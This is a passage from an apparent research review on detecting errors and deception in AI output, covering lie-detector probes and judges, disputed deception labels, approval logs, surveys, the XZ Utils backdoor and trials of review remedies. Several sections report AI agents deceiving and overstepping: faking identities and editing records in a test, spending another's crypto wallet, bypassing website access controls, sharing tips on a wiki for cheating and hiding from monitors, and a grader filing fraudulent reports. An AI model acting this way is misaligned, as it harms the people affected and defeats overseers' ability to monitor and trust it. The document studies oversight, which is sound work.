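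In the main test, Fox and colleagues did not let the judges reason step by step, to match the budgets of deployed systems. They also ran two of the designs on a Gemini model with some reasoning, and the gap between additions and omissions remained. But one of the two detected about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so the failure on single notes depends partly on the model or its settings. The researchers have a commercial interest in evaluation, and one of the tested judges was their own product, which did no better on omissions than most of the others.

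The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment were poor at catching errors, and they caught omissions about as often as other kinds. An AI judge would have helped little with the omissions, because those are the errors it is worst at catching.

### Detectors for lies told by AI models

Researchers have also built detectors for lies by AI models. Unlike people judging strangers, they can put the same question to a model many times and, for some models, measure the internal activity that produces an answer. A black-box detector reads only the conversation, while a white-box detector also uses the model's internal activity. The simplest white-box detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of internal signals and uses it as a score for lying.

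Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. To obtain a lie, they asked a model a neutral question, asked it again under pressure to answer differently, and looked for a contradiction. They then trained Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters to detect whether a conversation contained a lie.

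The trained detectors' AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random truth, rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking an untrained model. For example, a detector trained on factual lies did not generalize to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface features of each setting instead of something common to all lies.

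Larger models often did better without any special training. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the researchers' examples. Models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?". However, the examples came from constructed situations, some of which gave the model an obvious reason to lie.

A contest in July 2026 produced similarly high scores and some reasons to doubt them. Nineteen teams, including the AI research group EleutherAI, built detectors to detect deception by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The teams could use a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, as the judge. EleutherAI's black-box detector had the judge answer the question itself, break the suspect model's reply into separate claims and then decide whether any claim was deceptive. Its average AUROC on the validation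 data was 0.926, and adding internal signals raised this only to 0.945. Another team finished slightly ahead, at about 0.95 and 0.97.

The teams had repeatedly tested their detectors on the data behind these scores, and the organisers reserved separate data for the final ranking. The validation data also varied greatly in difficulty, as the organisers' basic judge had an AUROC of about 0.96 on one of the two datasets and 0.53 to 0.61 on the other.

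Some of the apparent lie detection was probably fact-checking. EleutherAI made a set of 120 conversations in which the suspect model always gave the same reply to a trivia question, saying that it did not know the answer. Earlier tests indicated that the suspect could answer the question in half of them. The replies contained no clue, yet three judge models separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The judges seem to have treated the suspect as able to answer whatever they could answer themselves. Sorting the conversations only by whether the judge could answer the question worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

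That method works only while the reviewer and the system under review have similar knowledge. When one of the two models in EleutherAI's test lacked the knowledge to answer a question, the other lacked it too about 96% of the time. An AI reviewer may therefore miss a mistake caused by a gap in knowledge that it shares with the system. A reviewer with less knowledge than the system cannot use its own knowledge to check the most advanced work.

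White-box detectors, which use a model's internal signals, don't rely on a judge's knowledge, but they can fail on new datasets. EleutherAI found that each of its five linear probes scored lies as more honest than truths on at least one new dataset. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that their probes worked across most of the domains they tested but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes can help, but an organisation would need to know that a probe works for the kind of lie it is worried about.

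### Why the labels are disputed

All of these scores depend on labels that mark which replies are lies. In studies of human liars, experimenters can create these labels by telling volunteers when to lie. An AI model may contradict itself for reasons other than lying, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three that make a label uncertain.

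- The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned that whining works, without any plan to mislead its owner. A model can likewise learn to give a misleading answer in response to a cue.
- The model may be playing a role. If the prompt casts it as a company spokesperson with something to hide, it may be following the fiction it was given.
- The prompt may have changed what the model treats as true. A reply that contradicts an earlier answer would then be consistent with the model's current belief.

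Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Distinguishing it from the other cases requires experiments on how the model behaves when its situation changes, because a single conversation rarely provides enough evidence. They argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that are certain enough to test a detector on.

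One alternative is to label as a lie any statement that contradicts the model's own apparent belief. Liars' Bench, a widely used 2025 test collection, takes this approach. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one set from the collection, in which a model has learned a user's gender and has instructions to keep it secret. A denial counts as a lie if the model shows in parallel tests that it knows the answer. This approach avoids judging intent, but it can label replies that mislead nobody as lies. EleutherAI gives the example of a reply that says Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

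The labelling method can greatly change the results. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with access to the full background, about 25% of the labels changed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared two sets of instructions for an AI judge that labelled another model's answers. The judge classed 57.5% of the answers as deceptive under the first set and 74.0% under the second. A human who reviewed the disagreements agreed with the labels from the second set in about 85% of cases.

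Many of those disputed answers left out part of the truth without stating anything false. This is more worrying because the model that wrote them had been trained under pressure to deceive. If a detector catches false statements more reliably than omissions, a model trained against it could learn to omit things instead. Fox and colleagues' clinical judges were also worse at catching omissions than false statements.

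Intent may not matter to a reviewer who only needs to decide whether to accept an output. A false claim that the tests passed is a reason to reject the work whether the system was lying or confused. Intent matters more after that decision, because a system that deceives strategically may behave well during later checks.

### From a balanced test to a stream with 1% lies

Hopkins and colleagues tested their detectors on equal numbers of lies and truths, which is a sensible way to compare detectors. The ratio of lies to truths does not affect AUROC, but it does affect how many false alarms an organisation has to deal with.

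If 1,000 outputs included 10 lies, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, set to catch 80% of lies, would catch 8 and raise about 68 false alarms, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. With an AUROC of 0.75, the best result on unfamiliar kinds of lie, catching the same 8 would cause about 450 false alarms. Both estimates assume that the detector's scores for lies and for honest outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

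For the detector with an AUROC of 0.95, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the balanced test would raise about 120 false alarms on the stream. An operator who wants fewer has to move the threshold to a range where small differences between detectors matter greatly. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to performance in that range. Even on balanced data, a detector that ranks cases well can misclassify many of them. The basic judge in EleutherAI's contest had an AUROC of 0.96 on the easier dataset, but its average accuracy on lies and truths was only 82%.

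The tests are also too small to measure very low false-alarm rates. Each dataset in the contest had 400 conversations. If half of these were honest and a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, the detector would raise about 15 false alarms for 10 lies on the stream.

Labelling errors also distort results more when lies are rare. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are lies and labellers wrongly mark 1% of the 990 honest ones as lies, they add about 10 false entries to the 10 real ones. A perfect detector would then appear to miss about half of the lies. Better data would need thousands of ordinary outputs from the work being reviewed, labelled accurately enough that the mistakes do not outnumber the lies.

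## Review in real use: logs, surveys and known failures

Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of which outputs were harmful, so the evidence comes from records such as logs of approvals, surveys and failures that someone eventually noticed. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they rarely show what a reviewer missed.

### Approval logs

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

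A rate of 97% does not establish that. The reviewer who catches 8 of the 10 harmful outputs in the stream of 1,000, with 30 false alarms, approves 962 outputs, or 96%. Someone who reads nothing and declines 3% of prompts at random approves 97% and catches 0.3 of the 10 on average. With base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

approval rate = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

so if users reject 3% of prompts, H can be no higher than 3% divided by p. If 10% of the prompts were harmful, users would be missing at least 70% of them. If 3% or fewer were harmful, any hit rate from zero to 100% would fit the logs.

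Comparisons within the logs are more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Many of these rejections are probably disagreements about design, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Still, users clearly do not accept everything the agent shows them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A user who studies the plan but approves each command without reading it will miss any command that departs from the plan.

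Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore describes the prompts left after users exempted many routine commands, and those remaining prompts should deserve more thought than average.

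Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval evidently lets some harmful actions through, although some of these may have run without a prompt because the user had exempted them. The percentage covers only flagged sessions, so it does not measure how often users miss harmful actions. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check. It did not report how long users looked at each prompt, which would help show whether they read prompts quickly or not at all.

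In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

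The reasons for interrupting only partly support that. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Experienced users evidently watch whether the work is going well, but these figures do not show whether they would notice a harmful action that looked like progress.

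Experienced users may also be a different group of people, since those who were relaxed about approvals from the start may use the agent more. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis in February 2026, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Trust can also grow for good reasons. When Anthropic staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In Lijo's model, a reviewer should check less as the drafter improves. However, an agent can complete a task and still cause harm along the way.

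On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Users may come to rely on the agent to raise its own doubts. This is reasonable when the agent is unsure, but it doesn't help them catch an agent that is deceiving them.

### Surveys of checking

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave usable answers to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked results at least some of the time. Only 13% said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

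Some people had stopped checking because the results were usually right. One wrote, "I have become more trusting of its responses." Others thought that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Neither answer is enough to tell whether checking less was sensible for their tasks. Several people skipped checking because nothing important depended on the result, which is the right choice under the formal models.

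Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this policy fails when errors are hard to spot. The policy closely matches truth-default theory, and people who follow it put the least effort into checking the most convincing errors.

These are self-reports, and people may overstate how much they check because checking sounds responsible. "Checking" can also mean very different amounts of work. Only 25% mentioned comparing results with other sources, and some only read the output for grammar or tone. Someone who looks up one answer in fifty could also truthfully report checking "sometimes".

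Seeing errors might make people more careful. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had seen several fabricated citations rated how often they verified citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had seen none. John and colleagues interpret verification as a reaction to earlier errors.

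Checking could equally be what leads students to report encounters, because a student usually has to look up a citation to discover that it is fabricated. Students who never check will report no encounters, however many false citations they have used. The survey cannot settle which explanation is right, because it asked each student only once and the sample was not random. Following the same students over time would help, especially if researchers showed a fabricated citation to a randomly chosen group of them.

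About 82% of the students knew that citing invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. They also could not have relied on the tools' stated confidence to spot errors. John and colleagues gave three AI systems 60 problems in contract law and asked each to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave wrong answers with a confidence of at least 9 on 4 problems, Perplexity did so on 9 problems, and Meta AI on 19.

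### Drafts that clinicians used or discarded

A hospital's message system records what clinicians did with each AI draft, so researchers don't have to rely on clinicians' memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,570 patient messages from Stanford Health Care. Clinicians had used the AI's draft reply for 132 of them and discarded it for the rest. An AI checker then labelled the errors in every draft.

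The used drafts had 0.27 errors each on average and the discarded ones 0.69. Clinicians were therefore choosing better drafts, at least by the checker's standard. Obvious faults were less common in the drafts they used:

- incomplete answers to the patient's question, by 8.0 percentage points;
- a lack of empathy, by 4.0 points;
- information from another patient's record, by 2.4 points;
- the wrong patient's name in the greeting, by 2.3 points.

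Some subtler faults were slightly more common in the used drafts. Failures to escalate urgent cases were up by 1.1 points, and departures from clinical guidelines by 0.9. Missing advice about when to seek further help and omitted alternative diagnoses were each up by less than half a point. Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, because a clinician can reject a draft with an obvious flaw at a glance but has to think through the case again to notice an omission.

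The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. One draft out of 132 is about 0.8 percentage points, so each of these increases amounts to only one or two drafts. The checker was also unreliable, finding only 58% of the errors that a physician marked in 100 of the drafts.

Even a solid difference would not give a miss rate, because the checker examined the AI's draft, not the message the clinician sent. Clinicians may have corrected some errors in the drafts they used, and they may have discarded other drafts for their length or tone without noticing an error. In the planted-error trial with 20 primary care physicians, the researchers knew both which errors the drafts contained and what each physician sent.

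### Citations that nobody looked up

Court records occasionally show a whole chain of review failing. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent court decisions. The wife's side pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500. It suspected that generative AI had invented the citations.

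Either the lawyer or the judge could have caught this error by searching a legal database for the case, which takes minutes, so lack of skill cannot explain why they missed it. Most likely the lawyer relied on the software and the judge relied on the lawyer. Adding reviewers does little if each assumes that someone else has checked. The error came to light when it reached the person who had lost because of the order, who had a strong reason to check.

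Peer reviewers miss fabricated references too. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS (an AI conference) and USENIX Security (a computer security conference) contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Reviewers at such conferences mainly judge a paper's ideas and results, and they may trust its reference list without checking it. The estimate covers only accepted papers, so it does not show how many fabricated references reviewers caught. It also leaves out real references that do not support the claims they are cited for, which take much longer to find.

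### A backdoor after years of good work

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 shows how a person can use a good record to get past review. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements in 2021. Other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to share control, and investigators suspect those accounts were part of the same operation. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of affected servers.

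Few people were in a position to review that release. The maintainer trusted Jia Tan after more than two years of sound contributions, and the Linux distributions trusted the maintainers. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in files that looked like test data, and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that others were most likely to read. Reviewers who read the source code more closely might therefore still have found nothing.

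Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in XZ Utils in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, not while reviewing the software. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few systems in everyday use.

As trust grew, the contributor gained the power to publish without a reviewer. The case does not show that the maintainer also read each contribution less carefully, which would have had a smaller effect. A user makes a similar change by giving an AI agent full approval rights after several hundred good sessions. The parallel is imperfect, since Jia Tan seems to have planned the attack from early on, while an AI agent's good record is usually not part of a plan to cause harm.

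An AI agent has since tried something similar, without the years of preparation. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American reports that it researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and pressed one maintainer to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, so review worked, but the institute learned of the incident from unusual network traffic.

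### How OpenAI learned of its agents' misconduct

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, most of them date from May or June, and months passed before the company found them or made them public. On 26 June, for example, a model under test found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it for a payment, which OpenAI did not discover until September.

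In another June incident, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI grader scoring the agent's research task marked some responses correct and others incorrect, but didn't consistently flag the conduct. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, which would have clearly warned anyone who read it.

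The delays therefore seem to reflect a failure to inspect more than an inability to recognise misconduct. OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, which implies that some of it was previously unmonitored. Where monitoring was in place, it could be fast. AiNews describes an OpenAI system in which a model reads the full record of an agent's session and rates its severity within 30 minutes.

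Outsiders were the first to notice one case, in which OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. SiliconANGLE gives a shorter timeline, with the agents first managing to edit the wiki on 24 May and stopping on 22 June. A moderator spotted the traffic in June and began deleting pages. Visits from OpenAI's own network first appeared on 21 June, the day before the editing stopped, which suggests that OpenAI stepped in about four weeks after the editing began.

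Noticing misconduct did not always lead to action or disclosure. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that after OpenAI models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI had regarded the wiki episode as similar to misalignment it had already described in research publications. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company said that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The number of published incidents thus depends on what a company chooses to count as well as on what it finds.

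The latest incident on the list dates from 6 October, when an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. OpenAI disclosed it within ten days. Detection may have become faster, but a list compiled in October cannot include any incident from that month that takes three months to find.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that when an AI grader misses cheating during training, it rewards the cheating and so makes it more likely to happen again.

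### Models that suspect a test

Developers also rely on tests before release, but a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 test cases, a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Only the other 40 cases show how the model behaves when it hasn't mentioned this. By the rule of three, 40 cases without harm rule out only harm rates above about 7.5%, while 1,000 would rule out rates above 0.3%. Even the 7.5% limit assumes that the 40 cases resemble real use.

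A model that suspects it is being tested can still behave as it would have anyway, so suspicion does not prove that its good behaviour was an act. If it were equally suspicious in ordinary use, the test results might predict its behaviour there well. Test results are least reliable for a model that suspects tests but recognises real work, because reviewers would then relax based on results from a different situation.

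Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves this. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it.

### Only caught failures enter the record

Most of these records share a selection problem, since a failure enters them only after someone notices it. Naito expresses this as a formula. If reviewers receive V outputs, a share p of them contain errors, and reviewers detect each error with probability d, then

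errors on record = Vpd

errors that pass unnoticed = Vp(1 − d)

An organisation sees only Vpd. The same two recorded failures in 1,000 outputs could come from very different situations.

| Harmful outputs in 1,000 | Share detected | On record | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 38 |

A falling count of recorded failures is just as ambiguous. If 10 outputs in every 1,000 are harmful and reviewers go from catching 80% of them to 20%, the count drops from 8 to 2. A manager could mistake this for an improvement in the AI system and cut checking further.

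Selection affects which kinds of failure are recorded, as well as how many. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases, including 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

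Test sets built from real incidents have the same gap. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, all from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17% of these cases, but that rate is weak evidence of how often it would miss actions that neither employees nor later reviewers recognised as a problem.

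Studying only failures can also make review look worse than it is. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. But when an agent does use such evidence to correct an error, the run may succeed and so never enter a collection of failures, which means the 88% is not the rate at which agents ignore warnings across all runs.

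The cases of faults that passed review have the same bias, because faults that reviewers catch often go unreported. When a judge's clerk looks up a false citation and strikes it out, there is usually no appeal and no news story. Outsiders exposed the false citations in Georgia and the XZ Utils backdoor, but these cases don't show how often official reviewers catch faults.

Some real-world records partly avoid the problem because something outside the reviewer's control changes how much effort they can give. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This links less checking to more misses in ordinary work, without requiring a full list of the errors.

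Comparing the results of two independent ways of finding failures can also give an estimate of the total. Suppose reviewers find 8 harmful outputs and a separate monitor finds 6, including 4 that the reviewers also found. The monitor has found half of the reviewers' cases, so if the two work independently, it has probably found about half of all cases. That gives an estimated total of 12. Reviewers and the monitor have found 10 different cases between them, so they have probably both missed about 2.

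The estimate is too low when both methods miss the same incidents. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitor found every incident that employees had reported, and others they had not. But employees mostly report conspicuous misconduct, which a monitor is also likely to find. Comparing the two would therefore suggest that the monitor misses almost nothing, even if it often missed harm that someone had taken care to hide.

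## Trials of ways to keep scrutiny up

Records from real use can show that a review failed, but only an experiment can show which change in procedure would have helped. Most experiments on remedies have used letters, luggage, blood cells or human liars rather than AI output. Researchers have tried only one of the remedies below as a complete procedure on AI output. It uses a lie detector to choose which answers get careful review, and the reviewers in the trial were simulated. The tests of AI reviewers give some support to checking claims against evidence. Applying the other remedies to AI review means extrapolating from other tasks.

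Urging people to be careful does little. General warnings make people doubt true statements as well as false ones, and Lijo's warning to an AI reviewer barely changed how much the reviewer checked.

### Planting known targets

If people miss targets because targets are rare, an organisation can plant extra ones. Many countries require airports to do this with threat image projection systems, which add a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with such a system detected more threats than airports without one. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified.

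Becker and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback. They either scattered these through the task, with a T in every one, or grouped them in one block, with a T in half. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the original displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students took about 0.2 seconds longer to decide that a display had no T.

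Two later experiments used two targets, a T and an O. With planted targets, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other. The planted displays added a third to the work.

Planting targets helped people find only the kind of target that was planted. When every planted target was a T, people became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os, and the reverse held for planted Os. Planting ordinary bugs in AI-written code would therefore probably not help reviewers notice forged test results. An adversary would also have a reason to choose a kind of harm that the organisation never plants.

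Eye tracking suggests why the benefit was so narrow. With planted targets, people looked at about as many objects as before (16.8 compared with 16.5 on displays without a target), but they looked first at objects resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often. The share of real targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. So planting mostly redirected checking effort. In the other three experiments, people also searched slightly longer, so planting may sometimes increase effort too.

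Becker and colleagues suggest that planting improves discrimination, because hits rose without extra false alarms. But false alarms were so rare that they might not have revealed a modest change in the criterion, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not calculate d′.

False alarms did rise in a harder task. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted targets with the double reading used for mammograms in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the planted-target protocol, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target, followed by feedback. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% for the same workload. The participants were mostly students, and they knew about the planted images.

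When the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, planting probably raised hits, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%. Discrimination was about the same under both procedures. In an easier version with letters, weak evidence suggested that planting improved discrimination, but people took 23 seconds instead of 14 to decide that an image had no target. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so a small difference in discrimination could have gone unnoticed. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

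A hospital cannot recall a fifth of healthy women for more tests, and a 20% false-alarm rate would produce about 198 false alarms in the stream of 1,000 outputs.

An earlier series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) supports the same conclusion. According to Peltier and Becker, the seven remedies tried included having two people search together, forcing slower answers, putting several targets in one picture and mixing common targets with rare ones. They report that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets. Participants searched 1,000 pictures of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 pictures, half of which contained a target. With the bursts, participants did not miss targets more often when targets were rare than when they were frequent. False alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had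 made participants' criterion for reporting a target less strict.

Chen and Howe interpret the same series slightly differently. They report that common targets helped people find rare ones of the same category, such as when both were tools, but that a water bottle in 44% of the pictures did not help anyone find a gun that appeared in 1%. They add that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen pictures, which is a reason to plant targets throughout the work.

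### Changing how people search, or who searches

Several attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed. In studies that Becker and colleagues review, an eye tracker showed people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, but they searched no more thoroughly and the low-prevalence effect was just as large. Showing half of the objects first and the rest later did not help either. These results suggest that review software may not improve scrutiny by highlighting unread lines or making a reviewer scroll to the end before approving.

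Changing the question worked better. When Taylor and colleagues asked people which object most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But people then select something in every picture. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the selected object was a target, the effect returned.

A reviewer could similarly name the most suspicious claim in every AI output. If a lookup or a test then decided whether that claim was correct, the reviewer's criterion would have less chance to affect the result than in Gillies and Kosovicheva's second step. Checking 1,000 outputs this way would take 1,000 lookups or tests, and nobody seems to have tried it.

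An organisation could also choose reviewers who are good at finding rare errors. In Peltier and Becker's study of 141 students, five measures, including visual memory and introversion, together accounted for more than half of the variation in how well people found rare targets. One of the five, accuracy when half of the displays contained a target, had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy when 10% did. An organisation could therefore test candidates with common errors, which takes far less time than testing them with rare ones. The study did not test whether people selected this way miss fewer errors at work.

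### Feedback that changes expectations

Feedback can help or harm scrutiny, depending on what it leads people to expect. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, telling people after every picture whether they were right was associated with a stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare. Summaries after each block of pictures had no reliable effect, although all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

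False feedback can lower people's criterion for reporting a target. Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed a target in 20% of the pictures they had correctly judged to have none, which raised both hits and false alarms. An employer would struggle to keep this up, because a reviewer who reopened one of the supposed misses would find nothing wrong with it.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested an honest alternative, which is to give feedback only on a set of examples chosen so that harmful ones are common. They ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which the instructions in the group's earlier experiments described as cancerous.

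Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third came with feedback and determined the prizes. Of these feedback images, 20% showed blasts for some participants and 50% for others. Half of the groups answered yes or no, and the other half gave a probability.

With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. With 50% blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. Like planting, balanced feedback makes reviewers' criterion for flagging a case less strict. It leaves their real work unchanged, but somebody must first collect enough examples with known answers.

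### More reviewers with the same bias

Adding reviewers and taking the majority answer can increase the share of rare cases missed. Epping and colleagues tested this with data from two earlier experiments, in which 96 students classified the same kind of cell images. The students knew what share were blasts and received no feedback during the main task. When 10% were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. When the researchers took seven judgements of each image at random and used the majority answer, the share missed was even larger.

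The arithmetic of voting explains this. Suppose each of three reviewers independently misses a harmful output with probability m. The majority misses it if all three do, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

majority's miss rate = m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

Subtracting m shows how much voting changes the miss rate:

change = m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

The first two factors are positive, so the sign depends on 2m − 1. Voting reduces misses if m is below 50% and increases them if m is above 50%. Larger crowds magnify both effects.

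| One reviewer misses | Majority of 3 misses | Majority of 7 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 28% | 20% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 65% | 72% | 80% |

When blast prevalence was 25% or higher, individuals missed fewer than half of the blasts, and crowds did better. Voting reduced false alarms in nearly every condition, so a panel's overall accuracy could rise even as it missed more of the rare harmful outputs.

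Even when m is below 50%, the formula overstates the benefit of voting because it assumes that reviewers err independently. If 40% of harmful outputs look fine to everyone and the other 60% look wrong to everyone, a single reviewer and a panel of a hundred both miss 40%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to miss the same harmful outputs. Voting should help more with different models, or with reviewers who see different evidence.

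Another option is to investigate an output if any one reviewer flags it. Three independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% would all miss the same harmful output only 13% of the time. If each flags 3% of sound outputs, false alarms on the stream rise from 30 to about 86. Shared blind spots would reduce the gain here too. The double reading in Victoria is instead a majority vote of two out of three, because the third radiologist settles disagreements.

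Epping and colleagues found a way to keep the benefit of a crowd without its bias, using the probabilities that some participants in the field experiment gave. It corrects each probability p with the formula

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

where f(p) is the corrected probability, β moves all estimates up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. They did this for each participant and then again for the average of nine participants.

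Correcting only the individual estimates raised misses to about 58% of blasts when 20% of the feedback images were blasts. The average of nine corrected estimates still missed about 55%. The second correction reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Crowds of nine who answered yes or no in the same feedback condition missed 28%.

The second correction worked because the crowd's averages were systematically too low. Roughly three-quarters of the images with an average estimate between about 29% and 43% were blasts. A likely reason is that nine people who are each mildly suspicious together provide stronger evidence than any one of them, and a plain average ignores this. Because the correction keeps the images in the same order, it has the same effect as flagging images at a lower average.

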